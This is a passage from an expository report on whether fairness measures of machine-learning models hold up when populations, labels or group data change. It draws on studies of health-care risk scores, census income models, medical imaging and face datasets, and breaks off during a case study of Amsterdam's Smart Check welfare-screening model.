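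To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict, so retrained models are a better guide to what a new label could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

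Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%.

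The problem in this study was the choice of target, not a population shift. The algorithm predicted patients' costs well but was wrong about how ill those same patients were, and a test on new patients from the same hospital would have given the same result. Population still matters because the link between cost and illness depends on access to care, which varies from place to place.

### One model at two hospitals

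Imagine a model that flags patients for extra care at two hospitals. The intended criterion is that flagged patients should be equally likely to be seriously ill in both groups. Of every 100 flagged patients, 60 are ill in group A and 80 in group B, so the model sets a higher bar for group B. Neither hospital can see this, because each counts a patient as ill only if a doctor has recorded a diagnosis. At the first hospital, doctors have diagnosed 80% of the ill patients in group A but only 60% of those in group B, who live further from a clinic. At the second, doctors have diagnosed 80% in both groups.

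| Per 100 flagged patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 60 | 80 |
| Diagnosed at the first hospital | 48 | 48 |
| Diagnosed at the second hospital | 48 | 64 |

The model passes a test of predictive parity at the first hospital and fails it at the second, although it treats patients identically at both. The pass at the first hospital is wrong because access to care is unequal there. Unequal access can also make the model fail when it should pass. If 75 of every 100 flagged patients in each group were ill, the model would rightly pass at the second hospital but fail at the first, where the recorded figures would be 60% and 45%.

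The same arithmetic applies when the label is an investigator's finding, such as "investigation-worthy" in Amsterdam's welfare model. A city that checks one group more thoroughly will record more of that group's errors.

Missing diagnoses also distort one half of equalized odds, the false positive rate. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill, and a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Doctors diagnose every ill patient in group A but only half of those in group B, and which patients they miss is unrelated to the features the model uses. The recorded true positive rate is 80% in both groups, because the 100 diagnosed patients in group B are typical of all 200 who are ill. But the hospital records the other 900 patients in group B as healthy. The model flags 80 of the 100 who are ill but undiagnosed and 80 of the 800 who are healthy, so group B's recorded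 false positive rate is 160/900, or about 18%, compared with 10% in group A.

In the records, group B seems to have a base rate of 10% instead of 20%. A real fall in the base rate alone would not change the false positive rate, but this under-recording does, because the patients recorded as healthy now include ill ones. The under-recording does not affect demographic parity.

Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) derived limits on errors of this kind in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*. Among people recorded as having the outcome, let p be the share who don't really have it, in whichever group that share is larger. If the model's decisions are unrelated to recording errors among people with the same true outcome and group, the measured gap in true positive rates is off by at most 2p. In the hospital example, everyone with a diagnosis is ill, so p is zero and the measured gap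 is correct. If one in ten people recorded as reoffending had not done so, the gap could be off by as much as 20 percentage points. Without the assumption about recording errors, the limit also depends on how many cases the records miss. If the records miss half the cases, the limit is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out.

### Testing what a model really predicts

In Jacobs and Wallach's measurement theory, a measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't capture something it was never meant to measure. For example, a depression questionnaire should not mainly measure anxiety. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) turned this into a statistical test of whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than outcomes it should not predict, such as race.

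The analyst chooses one or more acceptable stand-ins for the intended outcome, and one forbidden outcome. The analyst then converts the model's score into a separate probability for each outcome, using data set aside for the purpose. The conversion is needed because a score built to predict grades may contain a lot of information about race without looking like a probability of being white. For each person, the analyst calculates how far each prediction was from the truth and ranks the outcomes from best to worst predicted. The model passes if the forbidden outcome ranks worse than chance would explain. Any other result is inconclusive, because a good model can fail to pass when the sample is too small.

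Coston applied the test to a model that uses admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Gender was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 46% of students and the best for 2%, so the model passed. When race replaced gender, it was the best predicted outcome for 91% of students, and the model did not pass. A second version, trained to remove information about race, did not pass either.

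The result for race is partly due to the makeup of the data, in which about 93% of the students were white. After conversion, even a score with no information about race would give every student a 93% probability of being white. On the logarithmic scale used in the test, that prediction has an error of 0.07 for a white student, while an uninformed guess about above-median grades has an error of 0.69. Race would therefore rank ahead of first-year grades for 93% of students whatever the model had learned.

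A measure that doesn't depend on base rates gives firmer evidence that the original model's score separated students by race better than by the outcome it was trained on. Given two students who differed in race, the score ranked them correctly 89% of the time, compared with 63% for two who differed on that outcome, first-year grades. The evidence is weaker for the retrained version because its score had a correlation with race of only 0.10, down from 0.39.

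Coston also tested COMPAS, with rearrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. The score did not pass when the forbidden outcome was being under 25, and it narrowly missed when the forbidden outcome was race (a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025). A pass would not have shown that arrests are a good stand-in for crime, because the test assumes this. The test also depends on someone naming the right forbidden outcome. The designers of the health-care algorithm could have caught its error this way only if they had suspected cost, which they had chosen to predict.

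### When using a model changes the outcomes

Using the model can also change a proxy label. Suppose a hospital flags a patient to prevent an emergency. If the extra care works, the hospital records no emergency, and the flag looks like a mistake. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, analyzed how this affects fairness measures when the population stays the same.

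Let D be 1 for people who receive a treatment, such as extra care or a loan, and 0 for everyone else. Each person has two possible outcomes, Y⁰ without the treatment and Y¹ with it, but the records contain only one of them:

Y = (1 − D) × Y⁰ + D × Y¹

A new model leads people to make different decisions, so D changes for some people and Y changes with it, even though Y⁰ and Y¹ stay the same. A model that met demographic parity before its launch will still meet it afterwards, because selection rates don't depend on Y. Predictive parity and equalized odds can fail if treatment changes more in one group than in the other, since predictive values and error rates are calculated from Y. When only base rates change, demographic parity generally fails and equalized odds holds, so none of the three criteria is sure to hold under both kinds of change.

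In one of their simulated examples, a model uses income to predict whether a loan applicant will become a homeowner. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and an 81% chance with one. At first, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants in each of two groups. The model predicts that these applicants will not become homeowners, and it is right 55% of the time in each group. Lenders then use the predictions to help the group with fewer high earners by approving more of its low-income applicants. If approvals there reach 90%, the same prediction is right only 24% of the time in that group and still 55% of the time in the other. The model no longer meets a criterion of equal predictive values because lenders adopted a policy that helped the poorer group.

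Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining the criterion in terms of Y⁰, the outcome that would have occurred without treatment. Equalized odds would then compare, for example, patients who would have had an emergency if nobody had intervened. Treatment decisions don't affect Y⁰, so a model that meets this criterion before launch continues to meet it as long as the population stays the same. A change in the mix of people within a group could still cause the model to fail the criterion. Nobody observes Y⁰ for people who were treated, so analysts have to estimate it from untreated people, which generally requires data on everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

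### When the group is a guess

Many organisations don't record race, often for privacy reasons, and guess it from other data. Meta, for instance, has used zip codes and US census figures. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, guessed race from surnames in the COMPAS data. Some models appeared to have a disparity of 0.02 when the true figure was above 0.10. The guesses also reversed the fairness ranking of two types of model, so an organisation relying on them would have picked the less fair one.

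The people whom a method assigns to group B are really a mixture of B and A, which pulls their measured selection rate towards group A's. For two groups, Zhu and colleagues proved that

error in the measured gap ≤ true gap × (share of guessed A who are really B + share of guessed B who are really A)

This simple form requires that, within each true group, wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's decisions. The measured gap is then smaller than the true one, as long as the two shares add up to less than one. If wrong guesses and decisions are related, perhaps because both depend on a person's neighbourhood, the limit gains another term and the measured gap can be too large. The paper's advice is to trust guessed groups only when the guesses are good and the true gap is small, but organisations often measure a gap because they suspect it is large.

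The two shares in the formula depend on the population. Suppose an employer's model selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B, so the true impact ratio is 0.70. Suppose also that a method guesses the group correctly for 90% of the people in each group. The employer has two branches that differ only in the share of applicants who belong to group B.

| | Half of applicants in group B | One tenth in group B |
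|---|---|---|
| Guessed A who are really B | 10% | 1% |
| Guessed B who are really A | 10% | 50% |
| Selection rate, guessed A | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| Selection rate, guessed B | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Measured impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The four-fifths rule flags the model at one branch but not at the other. If the employer had recorded everyone's true group, this purely demographic shift could not have changed the ratio. The ratio changes when groups are guessed because the mistakes about a large group outnumber the correct guesses about a small one. The guessing method can also become less accurate in a new population, for instance when people move into a neighbourhood after the last census or have surnames missing from the method's list.

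Zhu and colleagues correct for wrong guesses about people's groups without knowing anyone's true group, by using three methods of guessing. If the methods make independent mistakes, how often they agree and disagree is enough to work out how often each is wrong, and from that the true gap. Zhu and colleagues argue that the individual guesses can then be poor, which protects people's privacy. On COMPAS the correction worked with guesses that were only 69% accurate. An organisation would need to repeat the estimate for each new population, since the error rates may have changed.

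Stand-in groups can also help improve a model, as Gupta, Cotter and colleagues found in *Proxy Fairness* (2018). They adjusted trained models to be fairer to stand-in groups and measured the effect on the real ones. Their main criterion was that the share of each group a model selects should match the share with a positive outcome in the data. On a standard benchmark, adjusting by gender cut the average error across racial groups from 3.7 to 2.2 percentage points, almost as much as adjusting by race itself (2.1). Another experiment compared businesses in 16 regions, using whether a business belonged to a chain as the stand-in, and the error still fell by about 8%.

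The benefit depended on the criterion. When the aim was equal true positive rates, adjusting by gender barely helped the racial groups, reducing the error from 8.7 to 8.5 points. Gupta and colleagues also show that a badly chosen stand-in can make a model less accurate and less fair to the real groups. Their training and test examples came from the same datasets, so the experiments don't show whether the gains would hold in a population where the stand-in and the real groups overlap differently.

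## Experiments that train in one population and test in another

To test whether a model's fairness carries over to a new population, researchers train the model on data from one place or year (the source) and measure the gap between groups on source cases held back from training. They then measure the gap again on cases from another place or year (the target). In a calculation, researchers can change only the base rates or only the group shares, but two real hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping all at once. These experiments are therefore better at showing how far the gap moves than why it moves.

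### Between states and years

For years, the standard dataset for testing fairness methods was UCI Adult, which comes from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it. They built a replacement from the American Community Survey, which the bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The new dataset covers every state for each year from 2014 to 2018, so a researcher can train a model in one state or year and test it in another.

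Ding and colleagues trained income models in single states and tested each one in its own state and in the other 49. They measured accuracy and the gap in selection rates by race, where "selected" means that the model predicts an income above $50,000. They tested the models as trained, and again after setting a different cut-off for each group so that each model met demographic parity in its own state. In other states, the accuracy and the gap of both versions could rise or fall unpredictably, and a model that met demographic parity in one state could fail it in another.

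Time made much less difference. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018, its accuracy fell slightly but the gap in selection rates barely changed. A model they had adjusted to meet demographic parity in 2014 still met it in 2018. Gaps in true positive rates were also stable, and the pattern held for other tasks, such as predicting who has a job.

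A likely reason is that selection rates depend only on the features the model uses. The national mix of occupations, education and working hours changes little in four years. Rising pay raises more people's income above $50,000 without affecting any of those features, which makes the model less accurate but doesn't change whom it selects. This is consistent with the tests by Chen and colleagues, in which the income label shifted far more than any feature between 2014 and 2018.

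Chen and colleagues also trained models on 2014 data from individual states, with women and men as the groups, and tested them on 2018 data from the same states. Accuracy could fall and the gap in selection rates could grow. This is less reassuring than the national result but doesn't contradict it, because the two experiments used different groups and different kinds of model, and in national data, changes in one state can cancel out changes in another. State samples are also smaller, so some of the growth in the gap may be noise.

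Race was the feature that differed most between states, well ahead of working hours, sex and type of employer. When women are compared with men, a different racial makeup changes the mix of people within each group, which can cause any of the usual criteria to fail.

The census data also show that whether a model meets a fairness criterion can depend on the population used to test it. Without any adjustment, a national model selected white people at a rate 17.7 percentage points higher than Black people. Ding and colleagues reduced this gap to 0.3 points by adjusting the cut-offs once for the whole country. When they instead trained and adjusted a separate model for each state and pooled the results, the gap was 0.6 points in favour of Black people, and accuracy was one point higher. Black and white Americans are spread unevenly across states with different selection rates, so the two groups'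 rates can be equal within every state and still differ nationally. A model that meets the criterion nationally may also fail it in a particular state.

### Between hospitals

Medical data provide the clearest before-and-after figures. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied two models. The first identifies skin conditions from photographs and patient details, and its answer counts as correct if the true condition is among its top three guesses. They trained it on about 12,000 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The second uses the first 24 hours of intensive care records to predict whether a patient will stay more than three days. They trained it on patients in a Boston hospital's general units and tested it on 10,442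 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units.

A third example comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. Their model identifies chest X-rays with no sign of disease. They trained it on images from Stanford in California and tested it on images from Boston.

| Model | Move | Groups | Measure | Gap in source (points) | Gap in target (points) |
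|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | United States to Colombia | age | accuracy | 1.05 | 12.86 |
| Long intensive care stay | general to cardiac units | sex | accuracy | 1 | 2.7 |
| Long intensive care stay | general to cardiac units | sex | selection rate | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Long intensive care stay | general to cardiac units | age | accuracy | about 7 | about 7 |
| Long intensive care stay, adjusted for equalized odds by age | general to cardiac units | age | accuracy | 0.8 | 11.4 |
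| Healthy chest X-ray | Stanford to Boston | sex | false positive rate | 0.1 | 3.2 |

On its US test data, the skin model was about equally accurate for every age group, and a reviewer could reasonably have called it fair. To learn what had changed in Colombia, Schrouff and colleagues compared the two datasets one part at a time. They assumed that age and sex influence which skin conditions people have, and that age, sex and condition all influence the photographs. Patients in Colombia were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 in the United States. After weighting the data to match patients on age and sex, the researchers found that three of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency. After they matched on condition as well, the images still differed. Among women over 65 with one type of skin growth, for instance, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three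 in the United States.

In the notation used earlier, P(A), P(Y | A) and P(X | Y, A) had all changed, so none of the results that guarantee a stable gap applied. The tests don't show how much each change contributed to the 12.86 points. They can also miss a difference when there are few cases, so a part of the data that seems unchanged may have changed.

#### The same gap, with different people behind it

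The intensive care model's accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and the cardiac units. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among those the model served worst in the general units and among those it served best in the cardiac units. A criterion that limits the largest gap between any two groups would give the same result in both kinds of unit, even though the worst-served age groups differ.

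This reversal may explain why an attempt to make the model fairer made it less fair in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions until they almost exactly met equalized odds across age groups in the general units. In the cardiac units, the adjusted model had an equalized odds gap of 0.16, compared with 0.05 for the original. Such an adjustment favours the groups that the model serves badly in the source. If the model already serves those groups better than others in the target, the adjustment widens the gap. Adjusting for demographic parity instead did not narrow the gap in the cardiac units and may have widened it slightly.

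The hospital's cardiac and general patients differed in sex as well as age. About 65% of the cardiac patients were men, compared with 50% in the general units. After matching on age and sex, the researchers also found differences in the frequency of five of the 30 other illnesses they checked. The model had no information about why a patient had come to intensive care, which Schrouff and colleagues consider a main influence on everything else in the record.

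#### What a gap leaves out

In the X-ray example, a positive prediction means "no disease found", so a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy. The false positive rate was higher in Boston than at Stanford, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. The new gap comes almost entirely from the 3.1-point difference between these increases. If both rates had risen by 3.9 points, the model would have met the fairness criterion as well in Boston as at Stanford, while missing a larger share of ill patients of both sexes.

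The new patients may not account for the whole increase. Yang and colleagues chose cut-offs separately for each dataset. If they did this for the Boston images too, part of the increase comes from the new cut-off. X-rays with no finding made up 10% of the Stanford images and 40% of the Boston ones, so with a cut-off tuned to the Boston images, the model would probably classify more people as healthy.

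### Whether fairness in the source predicts fairness in the target

An organisation choosing among several models will usually pick one with a small gap on its own test data. This helps in a new population only if models that are fairer in the source also tend to be fairer in the target. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the published version of the X-ray study. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods, several of which aim to reduce gaps between groups. They then tested the models on five other datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

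The models had to recognise healthy X-rays, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts. The researchers compared groups by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined, which gives 16 combinations of task and grouping. For each combination, they measured how often the models made the error that would leave an ill patient untreated. On the Boston data, ordinary training produced gaps in this error rate of up to 30 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. For enlarged hearts, where the gap was about 20 points, some of the other training methods closed it with little loss of accuracy.

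The correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was at least 0.5 in eight of the 16 combinations, positive but weaker in three, and negative in five. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, it was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were almost always the fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so a hospital that picked the model that was fairest in Boston would have tended to get one of the less fair models for its own patients.

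Gaps can grow from source to target even when the correlation is high. Suppose three models have gaps of 2, 4 and 6 points in the source and 12, 14 and 16 in the target. The correlation is a perfect 1, and the first model is still the right choice, but two of the models meet a 5-point limit in the source and none meets it in the target. So the eight favourable combinations support using source data to choose between models, but not assuming that a model that passes in the source will pass in the target.

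The 2023 version of the study directly tests the selection rule over 42 combinations of target dataset, task and grouping. On average, picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston gave larger gaps elsewhere than picking the model whose internal representation revealed the least about patients' groups.

### Faces in unfamiliar styles

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built a more recent benchmark, *Face4FairShifts*, from 100,000 images of faces in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The task is to predict whether the person shown is elderly. In one experiment they mixed the styles and split the images at random into training and test sets. In another they trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each style and averaging the results.

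| Groups and measure | Random split | Unseen style |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women, gap in selection rates | 7 to 9 points | 12.5 to about 15 points |
| Men and women, gaps in true and false positive rates added together | 7 to 9 points | 13 to 15 points |
| Black and other faces, gap in selection rates | 14 to 16 points | 16 to about 17 points |

Each range covers several methods for training fair models. The gap between men and women was larger on unseen styles whichever methods are compared, and the gap by race was only slightly larger. But Lin and colleagues used five methods in the first experiment and six different ones in the second, so the table doesn't show the same model on both source and target. The larger gaps are more striking because the second set of methods was designed to handle new styles.

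The mix of men and women among elderly faces differs between styles, but a difference in base rates alone would not change the true and false positive rates. The gaps in those rates were also larger, so base rates probably don't explain everything.

Lin and colleagues ran the same pair of experiments on FairFace, an older collection. This test comes closer to a demographic shift than the cartoon test, which changed the kind of picture rather than the population. They treated FairFace's seven racial groups as separate domains and tested each model on a group absent from its training data. The gap in selection rates between men and women was 10 to 15 points, compared with 2.5 to 7 points on a random split. The methods again differed between the two experiments.

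### Accuracy and fairness moved separately

Fairness and accuracy did not reliably fail together in these experiments, so an organisation that monitored only accuracy could miss a loss of fairness. In the 2024 X-ray study, how well a model told ill patients from healthy ones overall in Boston was a good guide to how well it did so elsewhere for all 16 combinations, including the five where the correlation for fairness was negative. In the national census data, accuracy fell while the gap stayed the same. Among the face models, accuracy in the comparison of men and women was 75% to 79% on a random split and 75% to 82% on unseen styles, so the larger gaps came with no general loss of accuracy.

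A simulation in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) shows that a team that checks only accuracy when the population changes can end up choosing a less fair model. The first model diagnoses flu from a person's exposure to the virus, age group and temperature. In the target population, the sites measure temperature differently, and the proportions of adults and children are different too. The model becomes less accurate as the difference between source and target grows. A second model ignores temperature, and its accuracy stays stable. But it violates equalized odds more than the first model does, probably because without temperature it relies more on age group, the protected characteristic.

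When Singh and colleagues added an equalized odds constraint to the second model's training, the model stayed accurate and close to fair. The relationships that the constraint depended on were the same in the source and the target in that simulation, but not in the Boston intensive care units, where enforcing equalized odds made matters worse.

### How often gaps grew

Most of the gaps with exact figures grew, but counting them would exaggerate how often fairness fails, because Schrouff and colleagues presented their two models as examples of failure and the Stanford X-ray model was an illustration from a much larger set. These cases only show how large a failure can be.

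The gap can also be expected to grow for a statistical reason. Suppose a new population shifts the difference between two groups' selection rates by 3 points, with either group equally likely to benefit. A model that starts with no gap will end up with a 3-point gap either way, while a model that starts with a 10-point gap will end up with 13 or 7. The same shift therefore always widens the gap for a model that met the criterion exactly, but only half the time for one that was far from meeting it. This is a problem for an organisation that relies on a model having passed the test, but it doesn't mean that populations tend to change in ways that hurt disadvantaged groups.

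The experiments that covered many cases had mixed results. When models moved between states, gaps sometimes grew and sometimes shrank. In the X-ray study, fairness in the source population was a useful guide to fairness in the new one for half the combinations and misleading for nearly a third. Fairness changed little over four years of national census data. Moving a model to a new place seems riskier than using it a few years later, although the evidence on time comes from one survey in a period without a major economic shock.

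### Limits of the data

#### Shifts that researchers create

Real shifts are hard to interpret, so some researchers create artificial ones. Singh and colleagues did this with the records of about 24,000 intensive care patients and a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Earlier researchers had built such a model from US veterans' records, which contained very few women. To imitate this, Singh and colleagues randomly removed half the women from the source data, which lowered their share from 40% to 25%. In the target data, they deleted the result of a relevant blood test for half of the hospital stays to simulate doctors ordering the test less often.

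A change in group shares can alter what a model learns, since fewer women in the training data means fewer examples of how the disease looks in women, but it can't alter a fixed model's error rates within each group. The researchers left the blood test out of the model and trained it to meet equalized odds between women and men. This reduced the equalized odds violation in the target data by 47% and lowered their measure of predictive performance by less than 1%. The 47% figure compares methods within the target data, so it doesn't measure how much the gap grew between source and target.

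Removing women at random also guarantees that those who remain are typical of those who were removed. At a real hospital with few female patients, the women who do come may be older or sicker than women elsewhere. The experiment's design excludes that kind of change. Singh and colleagues add that deleting test results mixes up how well a method copes with a new population with how well it copes with missing data. They planned to repeat the work across real hospitals.

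#### The same few sources

Several of these papers study the same populations. Ding and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *Context matters for fairness* (2022), another study of differences between places, all used the same census survey. Barrainkua and colleagues list that survey among the datasets best suited to this kind of research, so researchers will probably keep using it. The kidney, intensive care and main X-ray experiments all used records from one hospital in Boston. Of the five other X-ray datasets, only Stanford's recorded race, so every X-ray result about race comes from comparing two institutions.

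Two datasets can also differ because of how people assembled them. Two of the X-ray collections come from Bethesda, Maryland, but collapsed lungs appear in 4.7% of the images in one and 28.4% in the other, which researchers released for a contest on detecting collapsed lungs. If a model were tested on both, the base rate would change sixfold without any corresponding change in the people of Bethesda.

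#### Labels and groups

The outcomes in these experiments are often stand-ins, such as medical cost in place of illness, and the stand-in can change along with the population. Schrouff and colleagues call their skin diagnoses a "silver standard", an approximation to the best available diagnosis. Clinicians mostly recorded the sex of the US patients, while the Colombian patients reported their own. In Face4FairShifts, annotators judged age and race from appearance, so a model can score well by copying their impressions, and a gap may come from the annotators as well as the model.

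Even when the label is accurate, the choice of income cut-off affects the result. In 1994, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole US population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Because so few people in those two groups earned more, a model could be right about most of them by predicting a low income. One standard model was 85% accurate overall but 91% accurate for Black people and 93% for women, whereas models are usually found to work less well for disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000, the size of the fairness gaps changed substantially, and so did the accuracy a model had to give up to close them. The new census data keep $50,000 as the default cut-off so that they can replace the old dataset. Ding and colleagues used that cut-off in their main transfer experiments, and Chen and colleagues used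 it in theirs.

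## Amsterdam's welfare screening model, 2021 to 2023

Amsterdam tested its welfare model on past applications, adjusted it until it came close to meeting the city's fairness criterion, and then used it on people applying for benefits. In live use, the model again treated groups unequally, but it disadvantaged different people than before. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave its code and internal documents to journalists at Lighthouse Reports. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

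### The model

Amsterdam began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read each welfare application and sent doubtful ones to investigators, who could request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint story by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening, so that investigators would open fewer cases and find errors in a larger share of them.

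Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how each feature affects a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can reveal a person's ethnic group. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, describes a procedure in which one employee then checked whether the flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit.

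The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It learned to predict whether city staff would judge a case "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this judgment was open to interpretation. If staff had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the model would have learned to do the same, and a test that relied on similar judgments could have missed the bias.

The past investigations also differed greatly from ordinary applications, because caseworkers had already picked out most of them as suspicious. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process.

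### Why the city chose the false positive share

A needless investigation can cause stress and delay a payment that the applicant depends on. The city wanted to spread this burden evenly, so it chose to equalize false positive shares rather than false discovery rates (one minus the positive predictive value). It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions and did not adequately reflect the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

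The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because a city needs to investigate only the applications the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, it must also investigate some of the unflagged applications to find out how many were in order.

Comparing groups by the share of all applicants who are wrongly flagged, which is (1 − base rate) × false positive rate, has a disadvantage. The share can be equal in two groups even though an applicant who has done nothing wrong is much more likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate.

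### The objections of the Participation Council

In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council told the city to stop. The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam lists three concerns. The council regarded variables such as year of birth as discriminatory. It thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

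The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that any version would have won the council over. Some of the council's objections would have applied even to a model with no gap between groups.

### The first test

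The city first ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022, a stage it called the pre-pilot. Experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

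The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which the Pulitzer Center describes as rare. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model, and the last two rows of the table are calculated from them. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of applicants whose applications were in order, and subtracting that proportion from one gives the base rate.

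| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate (calculated) | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate (calculated) | 44% | 59% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants, both among those labelled "investigation-worthy" and among those who were not. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were still correct more often, because a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had that label.

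Lighthouse Reports presents these four measures as an example without saying which applicants they describe. The city supplied results for three sets of data: the training and test cases, the pre-pilot applications and the pilot applications. The base rates suggest the training and test cases, since more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy and combining groups with rates of 47% and 60% could easily produce that. But 17.68% is 1.29 times 13.70%, which matches the 30% gap in the pre-pilot. Either way, the base rates are far above anything the city saw in its ordinary process, so the figures don't measure the risk that an ordinary applicant would have faced.

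The high base rates also make the model look fairer on the city's chosen measure than it might have looked in ordinary use. Suppose that only 7% of applicants in each group were investigation-worthy and that the model kept the same false positive rates. The false positive share would be 0.93 × 25.86% = 24% for Dutch applicants and 0.93 × 43.88% = 41% for non-Dutch applicants. The lower base rates alone would widen the gap from 4 percentage points to 17 and raise the ratio from 1.3 to 1.7.

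### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. To reduce the bias, they changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 45 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the training data are investigation-worthy. In the Western group, each investigation-worthy case is weighted as 1.17 cases and each remaining case as 0.86. In the non-Western group, the weights are 0.875 and 1.19. Both groups then have a base rate of 52.5%, so a model trained on the weighted data is less likely to give high scores to people whose features are common among non-Western applicants.

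On the earlier applications, the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. The team did not try to correct the other gaps, and the gap between men and women remained. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look. The city told the public in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

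However, the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Unequal base rates prevent a model from meeting all the fairness criteria exactly, but reducing one gap need not widen another, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. The first model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, so flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants could have narrowed the gaps in both selection rates and false positive rates.

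Reweighting also affected a group that the city had not checked. The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and the difference was larger after the reweighting. A spokesperson later confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. The written criterion didn't specify which groups to check, so the city's choice of groups determined which side effects it could detect.

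Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had raised a similar problem in a letter to officials. He argued that correcting the model for migration background could leave it unfair to women with a migration background, and that correcting for them could still leave it unfair to those in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and the people it flagged faced real investigations. Lighthouse Reports gives the pilot's dates as June to August, the Algorithm Register as April to July, and Openresearch.amsterdam as April to August.

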